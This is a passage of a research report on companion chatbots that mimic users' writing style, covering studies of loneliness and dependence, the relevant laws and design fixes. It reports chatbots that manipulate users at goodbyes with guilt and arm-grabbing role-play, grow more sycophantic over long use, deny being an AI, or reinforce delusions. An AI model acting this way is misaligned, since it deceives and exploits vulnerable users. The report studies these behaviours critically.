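| Dependence | The user chats for longer, then sees less of other people or struggles to stop | Heavy users do worse, but nobody has traced heavy use to matching |
| Distress or false belief | The companion also reflects the user's mood or opinions, which makes them stronger | Some steps observed, mostly for mood and opinion |
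| Easier selling | The user feels close to the companion and accepts an offer they would have refused | Copying gestures raised spending in a shop; untested for chatbots' style |

Most of these chains start with matching making the user like or trust the companion more. Experiments have rarely found this effect, though none of them lasted for months. The later links can fail too. For example, disclosing an illness to a companion harms the user only if someone misuses the information or the user regrets sharing it.

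### Loneliness and heavy use

Companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. One study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared the loneliness of people who talked to the same chatbot every day for a week with that of people who had no chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a later paper from the same research group, attributes the relief to the feeling of being heard. A reply in the user's slang might strengthen that feeling, but so might any reply that shows the companion has followed what the user wrote.

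The benefit looks smaller next to other things a lonely person could do. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with about 300 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted another new student every day, some messaged a chatbot that the researchers had told to be supportive and empathetic, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those texting a student and by about 2% among those using the chatbot, who did no better than those keeping a journal. Students in both chat groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages doesn't explain the difference between them.

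These results can both be right. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but that it is unclear whether the feeling lasts. The human partner was also a fellow newcomer whom the student might meet on campus, unlike a chatbot.

The best evidence on whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent comes from a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

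The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four. An earlier version of the paper, which 404 Media quotes, said that some chatbot use had "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but the current version reports no such effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this does not prove that heavy use causes the harm. If a participant's flatmate moved out in the second week, the participant might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result, and the data would look the same as if the chatting had caused the loneliness. Random assignment protects the comparison between voice and text from this problem, because people whose flatmates moved out would have ended up in every condition.

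The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of chatting is better or worse than none. If the three modes had equal numbers of people, a comparison between two of them could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations but might miss smaller ones. The engaging voice is the closest the trial came to testing a more appealing style, and everyone who got it heard the same sort of voice. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more dependent on it, as the dependence chain would predict, but they may have been prone to all three from the start.

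Longer studies find similar links between heavy use and worse outcomes. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and also used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it. Disclosing a lot at the start did not predict heavier use later. So if style matching made people use a companion more, it might also lead them to reveal more.

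At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this lost time mainly explains the link between companions and lower well-being, but their figures are less clear. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people, and about 0.06 lower for reasons the model doesn't explain. The second figure is larger but was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

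The other large survey suggests that chatbot use and isolation each increase the other. Dunigan Folk and colleagues questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People whose chatbot use had risen felt slightly more isolated later, and people who had become more isolated used chatbots slightly more later. Folk told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop but warned against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

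Whether people choose AI support also seems to affect how much they value it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to an AI changed people's preferences about whether to discuss a future emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI companion, even when they had not chosen to talk to the AI. If one conversation can change that preference, some heavy users may have started as light users who did not particularly want an AI companion.

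### Dependence and attachment

The clearest sign that some users become attached to a chatbot is how they react when a company changes it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 ChatGPT moved to GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering.

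Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. People wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this loss and 15% of the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he sees a danger that a company's decisions can then hurt them. If a companion had adapted to a user's writing, its maker could take that away too. But these updates removed a sexual feature and some warmth, so the grief is little evidence about the effects of style matching. Reddit users are also likely to be unusually enthusiastic, and words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis.

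Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about whether to call such attachment addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article based on early clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that chatbot use can fit the framework for behavioural addictions and may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Two reviews are more cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although researchers often borrow criteria from gaming or internet use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief over Replika's lost feature as resembling withdrawal, even if it isn't clinically diagnosable.

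Borrowed criteria can make ordinary attachment look like illness. Someone who thinks about a friend every day, wants to see them more and is miserable when the friend moves away would meet loose definitions of salience, tolerance and withdrawal, three of the signs researchers look for. A more useful test is whether the chatbot disrupts the rest of a person's life. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, but that figure depends on what the questionnaire counted as dependence.

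The same review covers a study of Replika users' forum posts, which identified features that might encourage dependence. These included a humanlike appearance, a sense that the relationship went both ways, and messages in which Replika expressed intense needs. Style matching could add to the sense of a two-way relationship, but users could only name it as a cause in their posts if they had noticed it.

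The evidence on minors is thin. According to *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Danish high-school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier, and felt less supported by other people, than students who did not use chatbots. As with adults, the loneliness may have come first. The review of mental health harms also describes a study of forum posts about teenagers relying too heavily on Character.AI, which can show what overreliance is like but not how common it is. The trials of style matching recruited adults or university students, so whether teenagers respond to it more strongly is unknown. Folk's survey gives a reason for concern about isolated adults, because isolation predicted more chatbot use.

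*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project on how relationships with companion chatbots become harmful. The researchers are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The work is at an early stage and has not yet produced estimates of harm. Court cases will overrepresent the worst outcomes, and simulated users can't become lonely. But simulation would work well for part of the question about style matching. Researchers could turn the matching on and off for the same simulated user and see whether the chatbot also became more agreeable or more emotional.

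### Companions that plead with users to stay

A companion that begs its user not to leave is influencing them openly. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbyes (37%) contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so a companion can evidently work without these tactics.

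The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies, after which they could leave or carry on. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. These are the averages:

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app |
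|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement, but only the message counts come close to that ratio. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. People stayed because the hint made them curious or the more forceful replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. For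 example, one person whom the companion had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

The two most aggressive replies, the arm-grabbing and the plea, also made people much keener to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint did not, though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. People can therefore see an influence without objecting to it, contrary to what defenders of the hidden-influence view might hope.

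Style matching is harder to object to than a clingy message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" A user can screenshot that message, and a researcher can count similar ones by reading replies one at a time, but people can detect matching only by comparing many replies. If a company pushes matching too far and nobody notices, users will not cancel their subscriptions over it, as they might with a clingy companion.

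But hidden influence may not be strong. There is far better evidence that a blatant plea delays people than that style matching does. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, which suggests that it needs little rapport. This weakens the idea that a companion has to win someone over by copying their slang before it can influence them, although months of conversation might still make a difference.

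A companion could also combine the two and write "wait b4 u go i gotta tell u smth". De Freitas and colleagues did not vary the style, so they did not test whether this would hold people longer than the same hint in standard English, though that would be easy to do. They did not measure spending either. Extra time can be worth money to companion apps, which earn it from subscriptions, adverts and purchases, but staying 80 seconds longer out of curiosity does not mean that a user will buy an upgrade.

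### Copying style and copying opinions

The fear that companions reinforce false beliefs is mainly about chatbots agreeing with users. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extreme case in which a man talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. A chatbot could encourage such a belief whether it wrote in formal English or in the user's own slang.

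Jain and colleagues tested whether long use makes a chatbot more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 university students sent GPT-4.1-Mini their everyday questions in one continuous conversation, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet new questions, with and without that conversation as context.

Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another model judged whether each answer was overly agreeable, meaning it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. With the conversation as context, the share of overly agreeable answers rose from 59% to 71% for Claude and from 89% to 91% for GPT. The topics people had discussed didn't affect this.

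The second measure was perspective mimesis, the researchers' term for a chatbot reflecting the user's viewpoint. A chatbot can do this without agreeing with the user, for example by explaining a tax policy to a conservative user as a conservative would. Participants rated how closely each answer reflected their own perspective. The ratings rose only where the model could work out what the person thought. Its guesses were at least somewhat accurate about political views for 58% of participants and about personality for 88%, which suggests that people disclose a good deal about themselves without deciding to.

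Jain and colleagues mention linguistic style matching as a separate kind of mirroring but did not measure it. The distinction matters most in long relationships, because a model can learn both what a user believes and how they write from the same stored conversation. After six months, a companion might both agree with its user more and sound more like them. If the user was worse off by then, a researcher who had recorded only "mirroring" would not know which kind was responsible.

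If a user writes "my neighbours r def spying on me", a companion that agreed in formal English could do far more damage than one that questioned the belief in the user's own slang. To separate the effects of style and agreement, an experiment would need four versions of the companion, one for each combination of matched or standard style with agreement or challenge. Comparing them would also show whether agreement is more convincing in the user's own style.

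There is some reason to doubt that style matching would be harmful. Eder and colleagues found that shared opinions raised trust, while a shared personality did not. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on how chatbots and mental illness may reinforce each other, finds little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more open to its beliefs. In one study it cites, the chatbot's perceived intelligence was a better predictor than its perceived consciousness of whether people changed their minds. Slang and missing capitals may make a companion seem more human, but they are unlikely to make it seem more intelligent.

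### The anxiety loop

Style matching might also worsen users' distress through a feedback loop. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* suggests that a chatbot built for rapport could learn that anxious users engage more when it sounds anxious too. Those users would then write more anxiously, and the chatbot would match them again. No one at the company would have to plan this. The article infers the loop from the experiments by Castiello and colleagues, which tested only parts of it.

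Those experiments provide some support for two steps. The more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious-sounding chatbot, and participants in general wrote more negatively to it than to the calm one. Outside the laboratory, Chu and colleagues found that companion chatbots' messages became more emotional after a user's outburst, which supports the matching step.

Nobody has observed all the steps of this loop in the same conversation. The chatbots' personalities in the anxiety experiment were fixed, so the anxious one would have sounded anxious however the participant wrote. The researchers also measured the tone of participants' messages, not whether the chats left them more anxious. Someone may write more about their worries to an anxious chatbot and feel better for it. The loop also requires a system that adapts to each user separately. A company that tuned one companion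 for everybody would have reason to make it calm, because participants on the whole preferred the calm chatbot.

Even a complete loop need not spiral. Let a be the share of any change in the user's tone that the companion copies, and b the share of any change in the companion's tone that the user copies. If a bad week makes a user's messages 10 points more negative on some scale, then after many exchanges:

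total rise = 10 / (1 − a × b)

This holds as long as a × b is less than 1. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, a 10-point rise in the user's negativity makes the companion 5 points more negative, which adds 2 points to the user's messages, then 1 to the companion's, and so on. The user's total rise levels off at 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 points, a quarter more than the bad week caused on its own. The negativity would keep growing only if a × b reached 1, so that each round added at least as much as the one before. The existing studies report correlations and average differences, which don't give values for a and b.

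For some moods, *a* may even be negative, meaning that the companion counteracts the user's mood. In the chats that Chu and colleagues collected, a sad message tended to get a more optimistic reply. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) looked at Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies to people's posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Users who had posted something sad or frustrated often wrote more positively after an upbeat reply from it, but some cheerful users became angry or frustrated. Both studies relied on what people chose to post, and neither tracked anyone's mood after the exchange.

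The loop also mostly involves emotional mirroring, and a companion can copy a user's style without copying their mood. If someone writes "im so scared abt tmrw", the reply "ok one thing at a time, whats first tmrw?" matches the spelling but stays calm. A developer worried about the loop could therefore limit how far the companion follows a user's mood and still let it match their style. Style matching would be part of the problem only if a system couldn't copy style without also copying mood, which may be true of a model that picks up both from the same lines of text.

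### How much of the harm comes from style matching

Researchers cannot yet attribute any of the harm they have measured to style matching, because the studies that measured loneliness, dependence and well-being did not vary it. Trials of style matching have measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction, mostly after a single session.

We can roughly estimate the harm from one route, in which matching makes people use a companion more. Suppose matching raises the intensity of use by 0.1 standard deviations, an effect too small for the trials so far to have detected. In the Character.AI survey, well-being was about 0.08 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity, adding together the two parts of the link. If the whole link were causal, matching would lower well-being by 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.008 standard deviations, on average, which is too small a change for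 anyone to notice in their own life.

However, the same average of 0.008 could mean that 99 users in 100 were unaffected and one lost 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a serious decline. Isolated users are the most likely to be harmed this way, since they have the fewest other people to talk to, and surveys of a few hundred volunteers would easily miss them. The estimate also leaves out harms that don't depend on heavy use, such as a purchase or disclosure that a user later regrets.

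A company could settle much of this by turning style matching down for a random half of its consenting adult users for six months, while keeping the chatbot's agreement and emotional tone the same. It would need to ask both groups about loneliness, time with other people and regretted purchases, and analyze users who were isolated at the start separately. Companies already have the users and software to do this, but they usually track session length, which would rise both for users who enjoyed the chatbot and for those who couldn't stop using it.

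## Where laws and developers draw the line

None of the rules described here requires a company to tell users that its chatbot copies how they write, though several require it to say that the chatbot is an AI. A company could still break some of the rules by matching its users' style, depending on whether the rule is about what the company intended, what it concealed, how it changed people's behaviour or whether it harmed them.

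The session companion from the earlier comparison is a good test case for the rules. It copies users' slang because its maker found that this made sessions longer, and nobody has told the users.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, although these are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines split the ban into conditions, and that a system is banned only if it meets all of them.

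One condition is that the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The standard example of a subliminal technique is an image flashed too briefly for anyone to see. A companion's user can read every word of a reply, and misses only a pattern across many replies. A regulator could argue that this pattern is itself a subliminal technique, especially if the companion matches function words, which people rarely notice. The company could answer that readers don't consciously register most of what makes any piece of writing pleasant.

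"Purposefully manipulative" fits the session companion better, because its maker tuned it to change what users do. A regulator would still have to show that the tuning was manipulative and not just good product design, which is where the philosophers disagreed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". If so, it could also cover a companion that had learned from users' ratings to win them over.

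The technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Under the act, that means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The company's own test results would help a regulator assess both objective and effect, since they record the change the company wanted and whether it happened. They would not show that the change was a distortion in the act's sense.

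Longer average sessions don't settle this, because some users may have just enjoyed the conversation more. But they didn't know that the company had adjusted the companion to keep them talking, and some might have left if they had. Better evidence would be users who set themselves a bedtime and kept missing it after the companion began copying their writing style. The guidelines don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, so a regulator probably couldn't rely on the personalisation alone.

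The distorted decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A case against the session companion would probably fail on this point, because ten more minutes of chat is not a significant harm for most people and no study has traced serious harm to style matching. The company's own data could change that, for instance if it showed that isolated users were losing hours of sleep. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which gives a company good reason to check for such harm but also a reason to avoid finding evidence of it.

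The EU also has a much narrower ban that does not depend on harm. Its audiovisual media rules prohibit adverts that use subliminal techniques, so the ban would not cover a text conversation with a companion chatbot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but does not mention writing style.

### California

California's first companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its "adaptive, human-like responses", so adaptation helps determine which products the law covers, but the law does not restrict how they adapt. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the company must say clearly that it is not. The company must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.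 Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California Legislature analysed in July 2025, was closer to the concerns about style matching because it also targeted strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally. The enacted law omits that clause, which might have covered the session companion.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, which protects users under 18. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong also expect both laws to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it.

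*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) lists behaviors toward children that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent in its chatbot. These include excessive flattery, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The chatbot also may not ask for spending that it presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. The list does not include copying a child's writing style.

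The law also defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or decisions. It bans dark patterns only in the interface for its own safety features, such as parental controls. A company therefore could not hide the time limit behind five menus, but the ban does not cover how the chatbot writes. A broader ban might offer a way to challenge covert matching, because the definition covers effects as well as intent.

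Intent mainly affects the size of the penalty, which is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the law's deletion of the earlier rules for known minors, including the break reminder every three hours, is not delayed. Neither set of rules therefore seems to apply for six months in early 2027.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes these products as simulating human connection through "sophisticated speech-mimicking algorithms". Legislators evidently knew that companion chatbots imitate human speech in general, but neither law addresses chatbots that imitate a particular user's speech.

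### New York, and the lawsuits against OpenAI

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces its definition of an AI companion, which includes retaining a user's preferences "to personalize the interaction and facilitate ongoing engagement". That nearly describes the session companion, but, as in California, the definition only determines which products the law covers. The company must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. It must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

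In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), Assembly member Alex Bores said that people may know they are talking to an AI and still start to treat it as human. He thought reminding them that it is an AI would interrupt the growing attachment. This is plausible, since students in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. But most users already know they are talking to an AI, and the reminder doesn't cover the chatbot's copying of their writing style, which they probably don't know about.

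A stricter New York law for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists them: for example, a chatbot may not tell a minor that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, or engage in flattery or sycophancy. It also may not use personal matters the minor shared more than twelve hours earlier. The law bans outputs that optimise engagement, but only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

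Style matching isn't one of the twelve design features, but the attorney general can add others that simulate companionship or deceive minors. A feature counts as deceptive if it tends to deceive them, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so the state would not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Adding it is probably the easiest way for any of these jurisdictions to restrict style matching without a new law. Penalties go up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy an algorithm it trained on unlawfully obtained data.

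States can also use their general consumer protection laws, which can apply to a feature even if nobody foresaw it. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users.

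The allegations are about agreeableness, not style. If courts accept the reasoning, a state could argue that style matching also builds trust, but it would still need to show what the company did with that trust. The comparison with therapists and salespeople suggested the same limit.

### China's draft rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and communication style and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a company could not design a service to induce dependence or replace people's social lives, or use algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would have to tell users they were talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

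The rule on design goals is a bigger threat to the session companion than anything in the American laws, because it concerns the company's aim and doesn't require proof of harm. The company could say it wanted longer sessions, not dependence, but a regulator might see little difference. The rule's final wording may differ from the draft.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules on manipulation go further than the laws do, but outsiders can't enforce those rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude adapt its tone to the setting as long as its values stay the same. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance, but allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support, but should also care whether the user has other sources of it.

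The constitution also has a rough test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the hidden-influence view, and the session companion's maker would struggle to pass the test. But the maker could put "match the user's slang" in the system prompt and leave out the reason. Claude would then receive an ordinary request about tone, which it would have no reason to be uncomfortable disclosing.

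An app's instructions can also lead a model to break its developer's rules, as when Day, which ran on an earlier Claude model, denied being an AI.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values, including honesty and human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgment. A user who asks for slang should get it, since the spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what someone wants. The five values give less clear guidance on whether a model should pick up a user's slang without being asked.

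Earlier versions of the spec were more specific about related problems. An October 2025 version added a section discouraging language that could promote isolation or emotional reliance. The guidance on sycophancy at the time said the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrased the question, which left the tone free to change.

These documents mainly cover what a model says and why. Where developers have given direct instructions about copying users, in GPT-4o's system prompt and apparently in Meta's for WhatsApp, they told the model to copy them.

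### The session companion under each rule

Suppose the companion's maker tested style matching on half its adult users for a month, saw their sessions grow by 10%, and then turned it on for everyone. The maker sells users nothing during the chats, doesn't lie to them, and complies with the rules on suicide protocols and age checks.

| Rule | In force | What the rule mainly tests | What users must be told | Is the matching allowed? |
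|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | February 2025 | Technique, distorted decisions and significant harm, all together | Nothing here; Article 50 covers being an AI | Probably, because significant harm is hard to show |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Whether users could mistake it for a human | That it is an AI, if they could be misled | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Listed behaviour with children, and risks to them | That it is an AI | Yes, as the users are adults |
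| New York, first law | November 2025 | Whether the company reminds users what it is | That it is not human | Yes |
| New York, law on minors | January 2027 | Listed features, and any tendency to deceive minors | No set notice, but it may not seem human | Yes, as the users are adults |
| China, draft | Draft of December 2025 | The company's design goals, and manipulation | That it is an AI | Unclear, if longer sessions count as dependence |

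After July 2027, a chatbot could still legally use slang with a 15-year-old in California. But Adam's Law limits children by default to an hour per session and two hours a day, so the company would gain much less from making sessions longer. The law also turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, which would stop most of the slow drift in style from one conversation to the next. It makes an exception for information needed to "enable user preferences". A company might claim that this covers a stored note such as "likes casual replies", which is more convincing if the child chose that setting than if the system inferred it.

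What the companion says could be illegal even where copying the child's writing style is not. "omg nobody gets u like i do" could be illegal because the companion is claiming a special understanding of the child. But "u could get the paid plan n then we could do voice calls" may be allowed, because it doesn't present the purchase as necessary to keep the relationship. Yet this is the kind of offer that copied slang would be most likely to help sell.

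### Four changes to the design

Brandt and Wang suggest that companies make style matching visible, let users control it, limit how fast the style shifts, and allow users to opt out. They base this on an experiment where a fixed style did slightly better than hidden matching. They did not test any of the four changes and leave most of that testing to future work.

A visible cue, such as a small indicator that the companion is adapting to how the user writes, would answer the complaint that users can't object to what they don't know about. It would do less to answer the objection to the company's purpose, because users wouldn't learn from the label "adapting to your style" that the company wants longer sessions. Users may also stop noticing an indicator that is always there. Some would be influenced even if they noticed it, like the people in De Freitas's experiments who recognised a companion's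 parting hint as manipulative but didn't hold it against the app.

The cue might also spoil the rapport, as the belief that copying was deliberate did in the experiment on mirroring between people. If users like the companion less once they know about the copying, the company was often, though not always, relying on their ignorance. Someone who announced on a first date that they were copying the other person's phrases would ruin the evening, even if they had only wanted it to go well. A company could reduce the awkwardness by explaining the matching once, when the user signs up, but more people would then forget it.

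A style control, or "dial", would let users choose how closely the companion copies their writing style. This would turn personalization into customization, because the user would decide on the style instead of the company. But many people never change a default setting, so the company would still be choosing for them. If it set the dial to the maximum by default, it would have a good answer to critics while hardly changing its product.

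The dial might not work very well either, because plain instructions to match the user were unreliable in tests by Kou and colleagues and by McMahon. A company would need to check that the dial's five positions produced five different amounts of matching.

Limits on how fast the style shifts are meant to keep the companion's character steady. They address the complaint that an adaptive companion seems incoherent, and may reduce overaccommodation. But a slow change can still be a large one. Suppose a user always writes in lower case, the companion never does, and each reply closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The companion's rate of lower-case messages would be 10% after one reply and 19% after two, but about 90% after 22. To prevent this, the company would also have to limit how far the style can shift.

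Smoothing also makes the matching harder to notice, so it works against the visible cue. *The Adaptation Paradox* also suggests that companions filter out a user's typos and unusual slang, which has the same drawback. Filtering would prevent some embarrassing imitations, but it would remove the copying that users are most likely to notice and leave the matching of function words, which they are less likely to notice. Some Replika users would also miss the typos, which they took as a sign that the companion was real.

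An opt-out is the most direct answer to the objection that users never agreed to style matching. The company loses little if few people use it, and few will if they don't know the matching exists, so the opt-out depends on the visible cue. Turning off the component that adapts the style does not turn off the model's own tendency to match, so in a system like Brandt and Wang's, opting out would do almost nothing. To make it work, the company would have to train or instruct the model to keep its own style, then send it the same messages in formal and casual English and check that the replies were alike.
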